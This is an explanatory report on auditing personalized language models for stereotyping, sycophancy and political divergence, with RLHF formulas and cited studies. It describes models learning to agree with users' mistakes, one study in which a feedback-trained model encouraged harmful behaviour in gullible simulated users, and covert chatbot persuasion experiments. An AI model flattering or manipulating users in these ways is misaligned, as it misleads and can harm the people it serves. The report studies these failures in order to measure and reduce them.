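Next, the auditor adds a statement that contradicts the cue. A user whose hobbies suggest one gender might state another, or a user whose dialect tends to get simpler explanations might ask for technical detail. The model's answers should match the ones it gives a user who makes the same statement without the cue. The auditor has to test this with indirect requests, because the models in the templated conversations rarely revealed their assumptions when asked directly.

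An audit needs many answers to detect a small gap. If about half of the answers to a yes-or-no question are "yes", an audit needs about 9,800 independent answers per cue to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two cues, and about 1,600 for a 5-point difference. Comparing answers to identical requests in pairs can lower these numbers. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends that auditors who test a copy of a chatbot check a few results by hand on the real one.

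### Cues under each training approach

The models in most of these audits received no profile beyond the cue, and they still changed their answers. Training one policy for everyone doesn't remove this behaviour, and the solution of the training objective shows why. Take two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in a cue, and suppose that every answer earns the same reward for both. The rewards then cancel:

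$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)\,/\,\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_1\mid x')\,/\,\pi^*(y_2\mid x')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x')\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x')}$$

The KL penalty preserves the cue's relative effect on the starting model's answers. Suppose the starting model gives a simplified explanation to 60% of users who write in one dialect and 40% of those who write in another. If simplified and detailed explanations earn equal rewards, training leaves these shares unchanged. If the detailed explanation earns 0.1 points more and $\beta = 0.1$, the shares fall to 36% and 20%. A gap of 1 point would push both below 0.01%. Training on one reward for everyone can therefore remove stereotyped answers that score clearly worse, but not those that score as well as the alternatives, such as a different but equally good list of films.

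Population aggregates and rater sampling share this weakness. With either approach, the reward may also depend on the cue, because reward models read the prompt along with the answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, if the cue shifts the reward gap between two answers by only 0.1 points, the policy's odds of giving one over the other change by a factor of 2.7. Auditors should therefore run counterfactual prompts through the reward model as well as the policy. Rater sampling has a further weakness when prompts reveal who will score the answers, as in the spelling example, because training then teaches the policy to use the cue.

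Conditioning on the user creates the strongest incentive to stereotype, because the policy can raise its reward by using any detail in the context that predicts the rater type. But the developer also has more control and can limit the context to stated preferences and past choices, leave out names, and include training examples where a cue and a stated preference disagree and the reward follows the preference. Swapping the explicit context shows how much the policy relies on it, but cues in the request itself need a separate test.

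With any of the three approaches, a developer could also have the KL penalty compare the policy's answers to each prompt with the starting model's answers to a neutral version without the cue. If the rewards are also the same for both dialects, the ideal distribution of answers is then the same too. This requires a reliable way to neutralize prompts, and it would also remove useful adaptation, such as simpler language for a child, unless the reward explicitly favors it.

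## Testing for sycophancy under each approach

Suppose users ask whether their city should cap rents. Half of the raters support a cap and half oppose it. Each rater gives 1 point to an answer that takes their side, 0 to one that takes the other side and 0.7 to one that sets out both cases fairly. The table shows how a trained policy answers a user whose request makes their view clear, assuming $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives all three kinds of answer equally often.

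| Training | Agrees with the user | Balanced | Opposes the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, or rater sampling independent of the prompt | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| Borda count | 12% | 77% | 12% |
| Minimum reward | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| Policy conditioned on the user's side | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Users rate the answers to their own requests | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

Across the population, an answer that takes either side averages 0.5 points and a balanced answer averages 0.7, so all three aggregates favour the balanced answer. Conditioning on the user favours agreement because the raters who score the answer share the user's view. Conditioning also raises the average reward from 0.66 to 0.99.

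If a policy guesses the user's side correctly with probability $q$, taking that side earns $q$ points on average, which beats the balanced answer's 0.7 only when $q$ is above 70%. A balanced answer may therefore score higher in a short chat, while a long history that reveals the user's politics pushes the policy towards agreement.

Training on an aggregate doesn't always favour balanced answers. If 80% of raters support a cap, an answer supporting it earns 0.8 points on average, and a policy trained on the mean gives that answer 73% of the time, whoever asks. Most users then hear their own opinion, although the policy isn't adapting to them. A test can distinguish this from sycophancy by asking the same question as a supporter of the cap and as an opponent.

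Factual questions work in a similar way. Suppose 30% of raters hold a misconception, and every rater gives 1 point to an answer that matches their belief and 0 to one that contradicts it. Independent raters give the correct answer an average score of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, but when users rate the answers they receive, those with the misconception reward the error. If most raters hold the misconception, independent raters favour the wrong answer on average too.

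### Users who rate their own answers

When users rate the answers to their own requests, training amounts to conditioning on the user, as it does with any prompt that reveals the rater. The example suggests that using raters who didn't write the prompt should produce a less sycophantic policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) states the same idea as a conjecture, and there doesn't seem to be a direct test of it yet. A direct test would show the same pairs of answers to each prompt's author and to strangers, train one policy on each set of choices, and compare how sycophantic the two policies are.

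The existing experiments cover only half of that comparison. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who rated replies to their own messages. On political questions, the model learned to infer the user's opinion from the question and agree strongly, even with extreme views. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users whose background suggested they were gullible, even when only 2% of users were like this, and it behaved properly with most others. Standard sycophancy tests often showed little change after training, so a general test can miss agreement aimed at a few people.

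People also seem to like being agreed with. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked to choose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, against 33% expected by chance. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

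OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began a full rollback three days later.

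The tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it. The update changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI also reports that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

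OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. One remedy it proposes is more personalization, including a choice of default personalities. That would let users choose a tone they like, but it wouldn't stop a policy from agreeing with their mistakes.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when training makes a policy agree more. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the rest. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

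$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The change shrinks towards zero as the probability the starting model assigns to its own answer approaches 1, whatever the user believes.

With a strong KL penalty, average reward alone determines whether training makes answers that agree with the user more common. With a weak penalty, a few very high scores can determine this instead. Suppose half of the starting model's answers correct the user, and all of these score 0.5. Of the answers that agree, 90% score 0.3 and 10% are charming enough to score 1. Agreeing answers average 0.37, and training at $\beta = 1$ lowers their share from 50% to 47%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it raises their share to 94%. A developer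 should therefore compare the highest-scoring answers of each kind as well as the averages.

The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Shapira and colleagues measure it by averaging, over all such pairs, the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the population's choices, the fitted reward is higher on average for agreeing answers exactly when this average is positive. Strong preferences affect the average more than they affect a simple tally. If raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, they pick it in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so the reward is higher on average for correcting answers.

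The formula usually fits less well when raters disagree, but Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough bias still produces a reward that favours agreement. For example, a bias above 0.11 is enough if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted ones are off by 1 percentage point on average.

### A bias that all raters share

Averaging over raters cancels opposite opinions, such as those for and against a rent cap, but not a habit of siding with whoever asked, because that habit pushes every rater in the same direction. Shapira and colleagues point out that their measure can be positive for prompts on both sides of a debate, so a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each side can still teach a policy to agree.

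Suppose every rater, out of politeness, adds 0.3 points to any answer that takes the user's side. For a user who supports the rent cap, answers that agree now average 0.8 points, balanced answers 0.7 and answers that disagree 0.5. A policy trained on the mean agrees with this user 71% of the time instead of 11%, and it agrees just as often with users who oppose the cap. Independent rater sampling gives the same result. Any shared bonus above 0.2 makes answers that agree score higher than balanced ones.

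Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also shift raters' preferences in one direction, and averaging wouldn't remove that shift either. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but haven't measured the effect.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for a bias towards agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative guess at the wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

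They then used best-of-$N$ selection, which generates $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger $N$ made sycophantic answers more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. A developer can therefore use the reward model to predict, before training a policy, which prompts will become a problem.

### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

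$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

The same formula works for other kinds of unwanted agreement. In the politeness example, a $\lambda$ of 0.16 lowers agreement from 71% to 33%, the starting model's rate. That is still three times the share that unbiased raters would produce, because the penalty removes only the increase due to training. The policy can therefore stay sycophantic if the starting model already was.

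Shapira and colleagues didn't train a policy with this penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. To use the penalty, a developer needs to know which beliefs are false and have a detector that recognizes agreement. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out inconvenient facts.

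*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a related fix for reward models that weight several written criteria. The researchers fitted such a model to the preferences of Gemma, a language model that judged answers by Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The fix forbids positive weights on undesirable behaviours and negative weights on desirable ones. A developer can use it against sycophancy only if sycophancy is one of the criteria.

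### Human choices and written rubrics

Agreement is a fault only when the user's claim doesn't deserve it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, uses this distinction throughout. Its grader, a language model, assesses how well supported the user's claim is and places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags inappropriate agreement when an answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. On 299 test answers, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

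The study first measured whether people preferred more agreeable answers in three datasets of human choices. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who use an open website to compare models. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment has annotators in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

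| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and the gap was often large where agreement was appropriate. For correct factual claims, for example, it was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed more on invalid claims about morals or relationships, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Human choices can therefore reward sycophancy, but they didn't do so consistently across these three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the choices, so their results don't show how much of the gap a trained model would learn.

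The small gap in Community Alignment does not clearly support the use of independent raters, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, describes a sampling method that makes the candidate answers more varied. At least 10 people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap would allow a direct test if the data also identified each prompt's author and included the author's own choice.

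In their second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using a language model as the rater. An automated search picked 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make such a rater favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasizing the value and one emphasizing its opposite. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong.

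After 1,000 training steps, policies trained on the emphasized values agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of the test messages, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites. The gap grew steadily from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. Policies trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately with 37.89%, so emphasizing the values accounted for only about 2 of the 2.95 points.

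The researchers chose these values to show the effect, and 20 random values produced gaps in both directions, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary rubrics cause sycophancy. It does matter for simulated raters, because different personas that all use the same supportiveness rubric would share its bias, and drawing one persona at random wouldn't remove that bias.

### Profiles, chat histories and memories

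The third experiment in the Meta study tested how finished models respond to information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a model in a conversation with one of 953 invented people. They sent these messages, preceded by different context, to 14 models. The long conversations in the table are about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) each.

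| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Matched profile | +6.97 points |
| Profile of a very different person | +0.35 points |
| Long conversation about mathematics, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| Long conversation with the same person | +1.70 points |
| Long conversation with a different person | +2.2 points |
| Matched profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 points |

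The matched profile raised the average sycophancy rate from about 22% to 29%. Every model became more sycophantic, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A mismatched profile produced no statistically significant change, so the presence of a profile alone doesn't explain the effect. Chats, by contrast, raised agreement even when they came from a different person.

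This experiment tested profiles placed in the prompt, not policies trained to be steerable. Training on personal rewards might enlarge the effect, as in the rent example, unless a shared check limited it. The invented people express their preferences more clearly than real users do, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller in ordinary use. They switched off the models' reasoning modes and didn't test whether reasoning would help.

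Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real chat histories. Over two weeks, 38 students each sent a chatbot about 90 of their everyday questions. The researchers then asked five models for advice on 10 personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

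| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The memory profiles were summaries of the same chats, yet in three models they had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the chats did. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize that came with the profile may matter more than the profile's contents. Chats with no connection to the user also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test on political topics, answers moved closer to users' views only when the model had correctly inferred those views.

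Context doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. It didn't for GPT 5.1, though that model's rate was already 41% without context. We can't tell from the study why GPT 5.1 differed, and the study's simple memory method may not match those in commercial products.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open-source memory systems. The benchmark is unrelated to the opinion and policy test of the same name in the Overton experiment. Its 1,700 questions are based on the long chat histories of 20 people, and 400 of them test for sycophancy. Some of these contain a factual error related to the user's interests, while others invite the model to take the user's side in a moral or social dilemma. The scores below run from 0 (complete sycophancy) to 100 (complete resistance), and the ranges cover four ways of supplying memories.

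| Model | Factual errors, no memory | Factual errors, with memory | Dilemmas, no memory | Dilemmas, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 37.8–44.4 | 83.4 | 43.4–51.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 88.6 | 55.8–62.0 | 87.8 | 56.2–67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.4 | 52.1–59.8 | 94.0 | 49.8–60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 40.8–56.9 | 91.8 | 55.4–60.6 |

Memory lowered scores across the whole benchmark by 26.2% to 61.1%, but these drops also reflect answers that mention irrelevant personal details or repeat themselves. Hu and colleagues found that the systems retrieved memories even for unrelated questions, and that the models paid more than twice as much attention to the memories as to the question, after adjusting for length. They wrote the questions to provoke errors in models that have information about the user, so the drops are probably larger than in typical use.

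Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on the model's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly chosen personas. The models generally became warmer and hedged more. When giving personal advice, they also challenged the user's framing more often, using the persona's traits to suggest another way of seeing the problem. In debates, however, they became more open to the user's position. The one model tested in longer debates abandoned its position significantly more often when the user's arguments drew on personal experience.

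Kelley and Riedl found no systematic increase in sycophancy on factual questions, but in the Meta study a matched profile raised inappropriate agreement on factual claims by 5.15 points. The choice of persona may explain the difference. Kelley and Riedl's random personas had no particular connection to the questions, and a mismatched profile in the Meta study also had almost no effect.

### A test with three versions of each message

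A developer can test a policy for sycophancy by sending it the same messages with no profile, with the user's profile and with someone else's. A grader who can't see the profile then judges whether each answer agrees with the user's claim and whether the claim deserved agreement. If the policy takes a learned code instead of a written profile, the user's code should come from their choices on unrelated topics. The test then shows whether learning someone's taste in writing also makes the policy endorse their beliefs.

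| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Much inappropriate agreement without a profile | The starting model or the shared reward favours agreement |
| An increase only with the matched profile | The policy uses what it knows about the user to decide what to endorse |
| An increase with both profiles | Any personal detail, or the instruction to personalize, makes the policy more deferential |

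The test messages should include correct claims. The claims in the Meta study's messages were all false, contested or impossible to verify, so a policy that challenged every user would have scored well. The developer should report rejections of correct claims as a separate type of failure. On contested questions, the developer should write a version of each message from each side and check whether the policy's position changes with the user's.

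A policy trained on an aggregate or with rater sampling needs the same test if the finished product will have a memory. The version without a profile is the most informative about the policy's training, because it reveals a bias that all raters share. Testing the starting model shows how much of the agreement was there before training. The developer can also give the reward model pairs of agreeing and correcting answers, as Shapira and colleagues did, to find out whether the reward causes the agreement.

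If a profile raises inappropriate agreement from 22% to 29%, testing about 600 independent messages per version gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Detecting a rise to 24% takes about 6,900 messages per version, or fewer with paired comparisons. Some messages should come from users who don't want to hear criticism. Without any profile, the models in the Meta study agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from those who seemed open to it.

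### Withholding profiles on factual questions

The simplest way to stop a profile from influencing a factual answer is to leave it out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest excluding profiles, or summarizing them differently, when a task calls for correction or disagreement. Asking the model to ignore irrelevant memories is less reliable. Hu and colleagues tried five methods that filter or compress memories before the model answers, and none came close to the scores without memory. The most effective improved scores by up to 20% but lowered performance by up to 8.5% on a test of remembering the user.

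Deciding which questions are factual is difficult. "Is ibuprofen safe?" has a general answer, but "Is ibuprofen safe for me?" may depend on a kidney condition in the profile. A developer could give the model only the facts that bear on the answer, such as the diagnosis, and leave out the user's opinions and personality. Past conversations need the same filtering, because they raised agreement in the Meta study even without a profile.

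For other questions, the model could first write an answer without the profile, then use the profile to adjust its length, tone and examples. A second check would test whether the conclusions had changed. This follows Kelley and Riedl's distinction between adapting how a model communicates and adapting what it claims is true. It takes extra computation and would work poorly for personal advice, where knowing the user sometimes helped models to disagree.

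Withholding the profile also doesn't hide a belief that the user states in the request. Models in the Meta study agreed inappropriately with 16.57% of the messages about factual claims even when they had no profile.

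## Testing for filter bubbles and political divergence

The phrase "filter bubble" combines three claims: users get different answers to the same question, each user sees fewer opposing views, and users' beliefs move apart. Any of these can be true without the others. Two people can get differently worded answers that cover the same views. A policy can hide opposing views by giving everyone the same one-sided answer. A reader might also get one-sided answers for a year without changing their beliefs.

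| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Users get different answers | The same question under different user contexts, compared with how much answers vary when the context stays the same |
| Users see fewer opposing views | A count of the views in each user's answers over time, compared with the count under another policy |
| Users' beliefs move apart | An experiment that assigns people to policies at random and measures their beliefs before and after |

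In the rent-cap example, a policy trained on the mean reward gives a balanced answer 79% of the time and takes each side 11% of the time. Two of its answers to the same prompt are of different kinds 36% of the time, even though it doesn't adapt to the user. An auditor who compared only one answer per user could mistake this random variation for personalization.

The same policy gives a supporter of the cap the case against it in 89% of answers, while a policy conditioned on the user's side does so in 5%. A supporter who asks the conditioned policy ten such questions has about a 60% chance of never reading the other side's case.

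### Separate, pooled and identity-conditioned feedback

Divergence can arise between models as well as between users of one model. If Democrats and Republicans choose different assistants, and each developer trains on its own users' feedback, each developer optimizes an aggregate over a different population. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* by training two copies of the same model, one on feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on feedback from an audience with the reverse split.

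The synthetic audiences came from OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew survey answers that can be broken down by party. For each of the 500 questions on which the parties differed most, the starting model wrote eight answers, each choosing one of the survey's options. Each of 50 synthetic users drawn per question preferred an answer that was most popular in their party to one that was least popular, and direct preference optimization trained the model on these pairs. The model never saw the user's party, so the procedure resembles rater sampling, but it uses comparisons instead of scored rollouts.

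The researchers tested the copies on 160 new questions with large partisan gaps. In a separate experiment, they trained one copy on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback and stated the user's party in every prompt. The table gives the share of test questions that got different answers.

| Comparison | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies with opposite audiences | 40.9% | 12.1% | 20.6% |
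| One copy, told the user is a Democrat or a Republican | 3–4% | 19–24% | inconsistent |

In all five runs for each model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. This consistency is the strongest result. Törnberg and colleagues didn't train two copies on the same audience, so part of the 12% to 41% may be ordinary variation between training runs. Qwen's copies still differed on 39.8% of questions when training excluded every question from the subject area being tested. Mistral's political shift carried over mainly to economic and welfare questions.

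The 90/10 split is a stress test, not an estimate of today's market. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points at first and 19.9 points when participants earned money for accurate answers. If two assistants shared the market equally and the gap was 19.9 points, each one's audience would split about 60/40 by party. A 90/10 split would require a gap of 80 points.

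The synthetic users also disagreed more sharply than real ones. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favour one of two options. In a real audience of 90% Democrats, 54% would favour it. In the experiment, every synthetic Democrat would favour it and every synthetic Republican would oppose it, so 90% of the audience would favour it. The copies diverged less with fewer passes through the data and a lower learning rate, differing on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

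To test a remedy, the researchers replaced part of each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. They used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and trained each pair once.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with different answers | 31.9% | 21.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 3.8% |

A second run of the unpooled setting gave 26.9% instead of 31.9%, so single runs can vary by at least 5 points. That variation is much too small to explain the 28-point fall, but it weakens another finding, that divergence rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9% as the number of synthetic users per question grew from 10 to 20 to 50.

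Mistral's copies diverged least when trained on separate feedback, but Mistral responded most to the user's stated party. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. This may be a coincidence, since the identity experiment had only one run per model. Still, a developer who pools feedback and also conditions on the user could remove the divergence between products and recreate it between users of the same product.

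### A simulated market of assistants

Törnberg and colleagues also asked whether divergence could feed on itself. They simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four assistants. User $i$ has a political position $x_i$ between −1 (left) and 1 (right), with two equal camps centred on −0.4 and 0.4. The appeal of an assistant at position $z_m$ is $-\alpha|x_i-z_m|$, where $\alpha$ measures how much political fit matters. After each round, every assistant updates on the average feedback $\bar f_m$ from the users who chose it:

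$$z_m(t+1)=z_m(t)+\eta\big[\bar f_m(t)-z_m(t)\big]-\lambda z_m(t)$$

The parameter $\eta$ sets how strongly each assistant follows its audience, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it is pulled back towards the centre. In the main setting, with $\alpha=4$, $\eta=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.01$, small initial differences grew. Pooling the feedback, or randomly reassigning it among the assistants, suppressed most of this growth.

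The equations also show when growth starts. An assistant slightly to the right of the others attracts an audience whose average position is about $0.4\alpha$ times its distance from them. Differences therefore grow only if

$$0.4\,\alpha\,\eta>\eta+\lambda$$

which in the main setting requires $\alpha$ to be above 3. The researchers derived $\alpha$ from the two choice gaps in the human experiment, under two assumptions about how different the assistants seem to users. The results were 1.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.0, and only the last is above 3. Habit could tip a borderline case, since 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

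The simulation has one political dimension and ignores price and quality, and its rounds don't correspond to any length of time. Users' positions stay fixed, so it can show users sorting into different assistants' audiences but can't show their beliefs diverging. Nobody has yet tested whether users notice the differences that such training produces and switch assistants because of them.

### ChatGPT's answers to two political personas

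Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, compared ChatGPT's answers to users with different politics. They used ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions to give GPT-4o four opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

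With Republican opinions in its custom instructions, ChatGPT suggested finishing border barriers and supporting school choice when asked for three ways to improve America. With Democratic opinions, it suggested clean energy and automatic voter registration. Other answers hardly differed. ChatGPT described the effects of climate change in much the same way whatever opinions it was given, and it always described voter registration as necessary. The news stories it chose had no clear relation to those opinions.

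The researchers also measured word overlap, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. Republican and Democratic answers had an average overlap of 0.24, whether ChatGPT had received the opinions through memory or custom instructions. Democratic answers from the two methods overlapped by 0.30, but Republican answers overlapped by only 0.23. By this measure, the two sets of Republican answers were no more similar to each other than to the Democratic answers.

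Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked most questions once per condition, so they couldn't separate the effect of politics from random variation. Chance seems unlikely to explain why border barriers appeared under one persona and clean energy under the other, but the study doesn't show how often such differences occur. It also didn't track whether users saw fewer opposing views over time.

### News readers with more control

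One proposed remedy for filter bubbles is to show people what a system has inferred about them and let them change it. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2021 with 102 American news readers. It used a news recommender, not a language model. Each reader voted 30 articles up or down. Half could also see the system's estimate of their interests and politics, and adjust it with sliders.

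Extremeness was the average distance of the recommended articles from the political centre, on a scale from 0 to 2. Diversity was the normalized entropy

$$-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}p_k\log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of articles in each of five political categories. A feed of only centrist articles scores 0 on both measures. An even mix of far-left and far-right articles scores 2 for extremeness and 0.43 for diversity. Moving a reader towards the centre can therefore reduce the range of views they see.

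In the experiment, the extremeness of readers' feeds fell on average by 0.20 with sliders and 0.08 without, while diversity fell by 0.17 and 0.16. But readers whose feeds started out least extreme used the sliders to make them more extreme, and the rest made theirs less so. None of the differences between the groups with and without sliders met the researchers' stricter threshold for multiple tests, and each session lasted only about an hour.

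Readers without sliders mostly agreed that their articles had been politically diverse, but far fewer agreed after seeing a chart of what they had read. A developer therefore can't rely on asking people whether a policy narrows their reading.

### Whether conversations move beliefs

The best evidence on everyday use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open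 conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

Other studies of open persuasion also find sizeable effects. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters in the United States by almost 4. Between a third and a half of the effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. But in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside studies. Velez and colleagues offer as a reason that chatbots can't force users into a persuasive conversation.

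These experiments mostly tried to change people's minds, whereas a filter bubble confirms what they already think. If eight weeks of covert support moved each camp 1 point further in its own direction, the gap between them would grow by 2 points. Even that may be too high, because in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, models instructed to strengthen people's views produced no detectable strengthening. Instead, the conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days. A filter bubble may therefore keep people divided mainly by withholding arguments that would have made them less certain.

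However, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu cite research on search systems built on language models, which found more selective reading and more polarized opinions even when the model was neutral. Experiments lasting weeks also can't rule out effects that build up over years.

Tailoring arguments to the individual doesn't seem to add much. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that customized messages and interactive conversations were not much more persuasive than a single generic message.

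People's beliefs can also become more accurate when a model personalizes what it says to them. In Proma, Pate and colleagues' *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 1,265 people rated how far they believed political statements, saw three other people's responses and could then revise their ratings. For some participants, a bot replaced one of the three. The bot had the correct answer (true or false) for each statement and adapted its news sources and style to the reader. Ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale with the bot, compared with 0.10 without it. Participants with the bot also chose to follow people whose beliefs were more accurate.

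The comparison group had no bot, so the gain may have come entirely from accurate information. A comparison with an impersonal bot that gave the same facts would have separated the effect of personalization from that of the information. The experiment does show that a model can adapt its style to each reader and still move them all towards the same facts.

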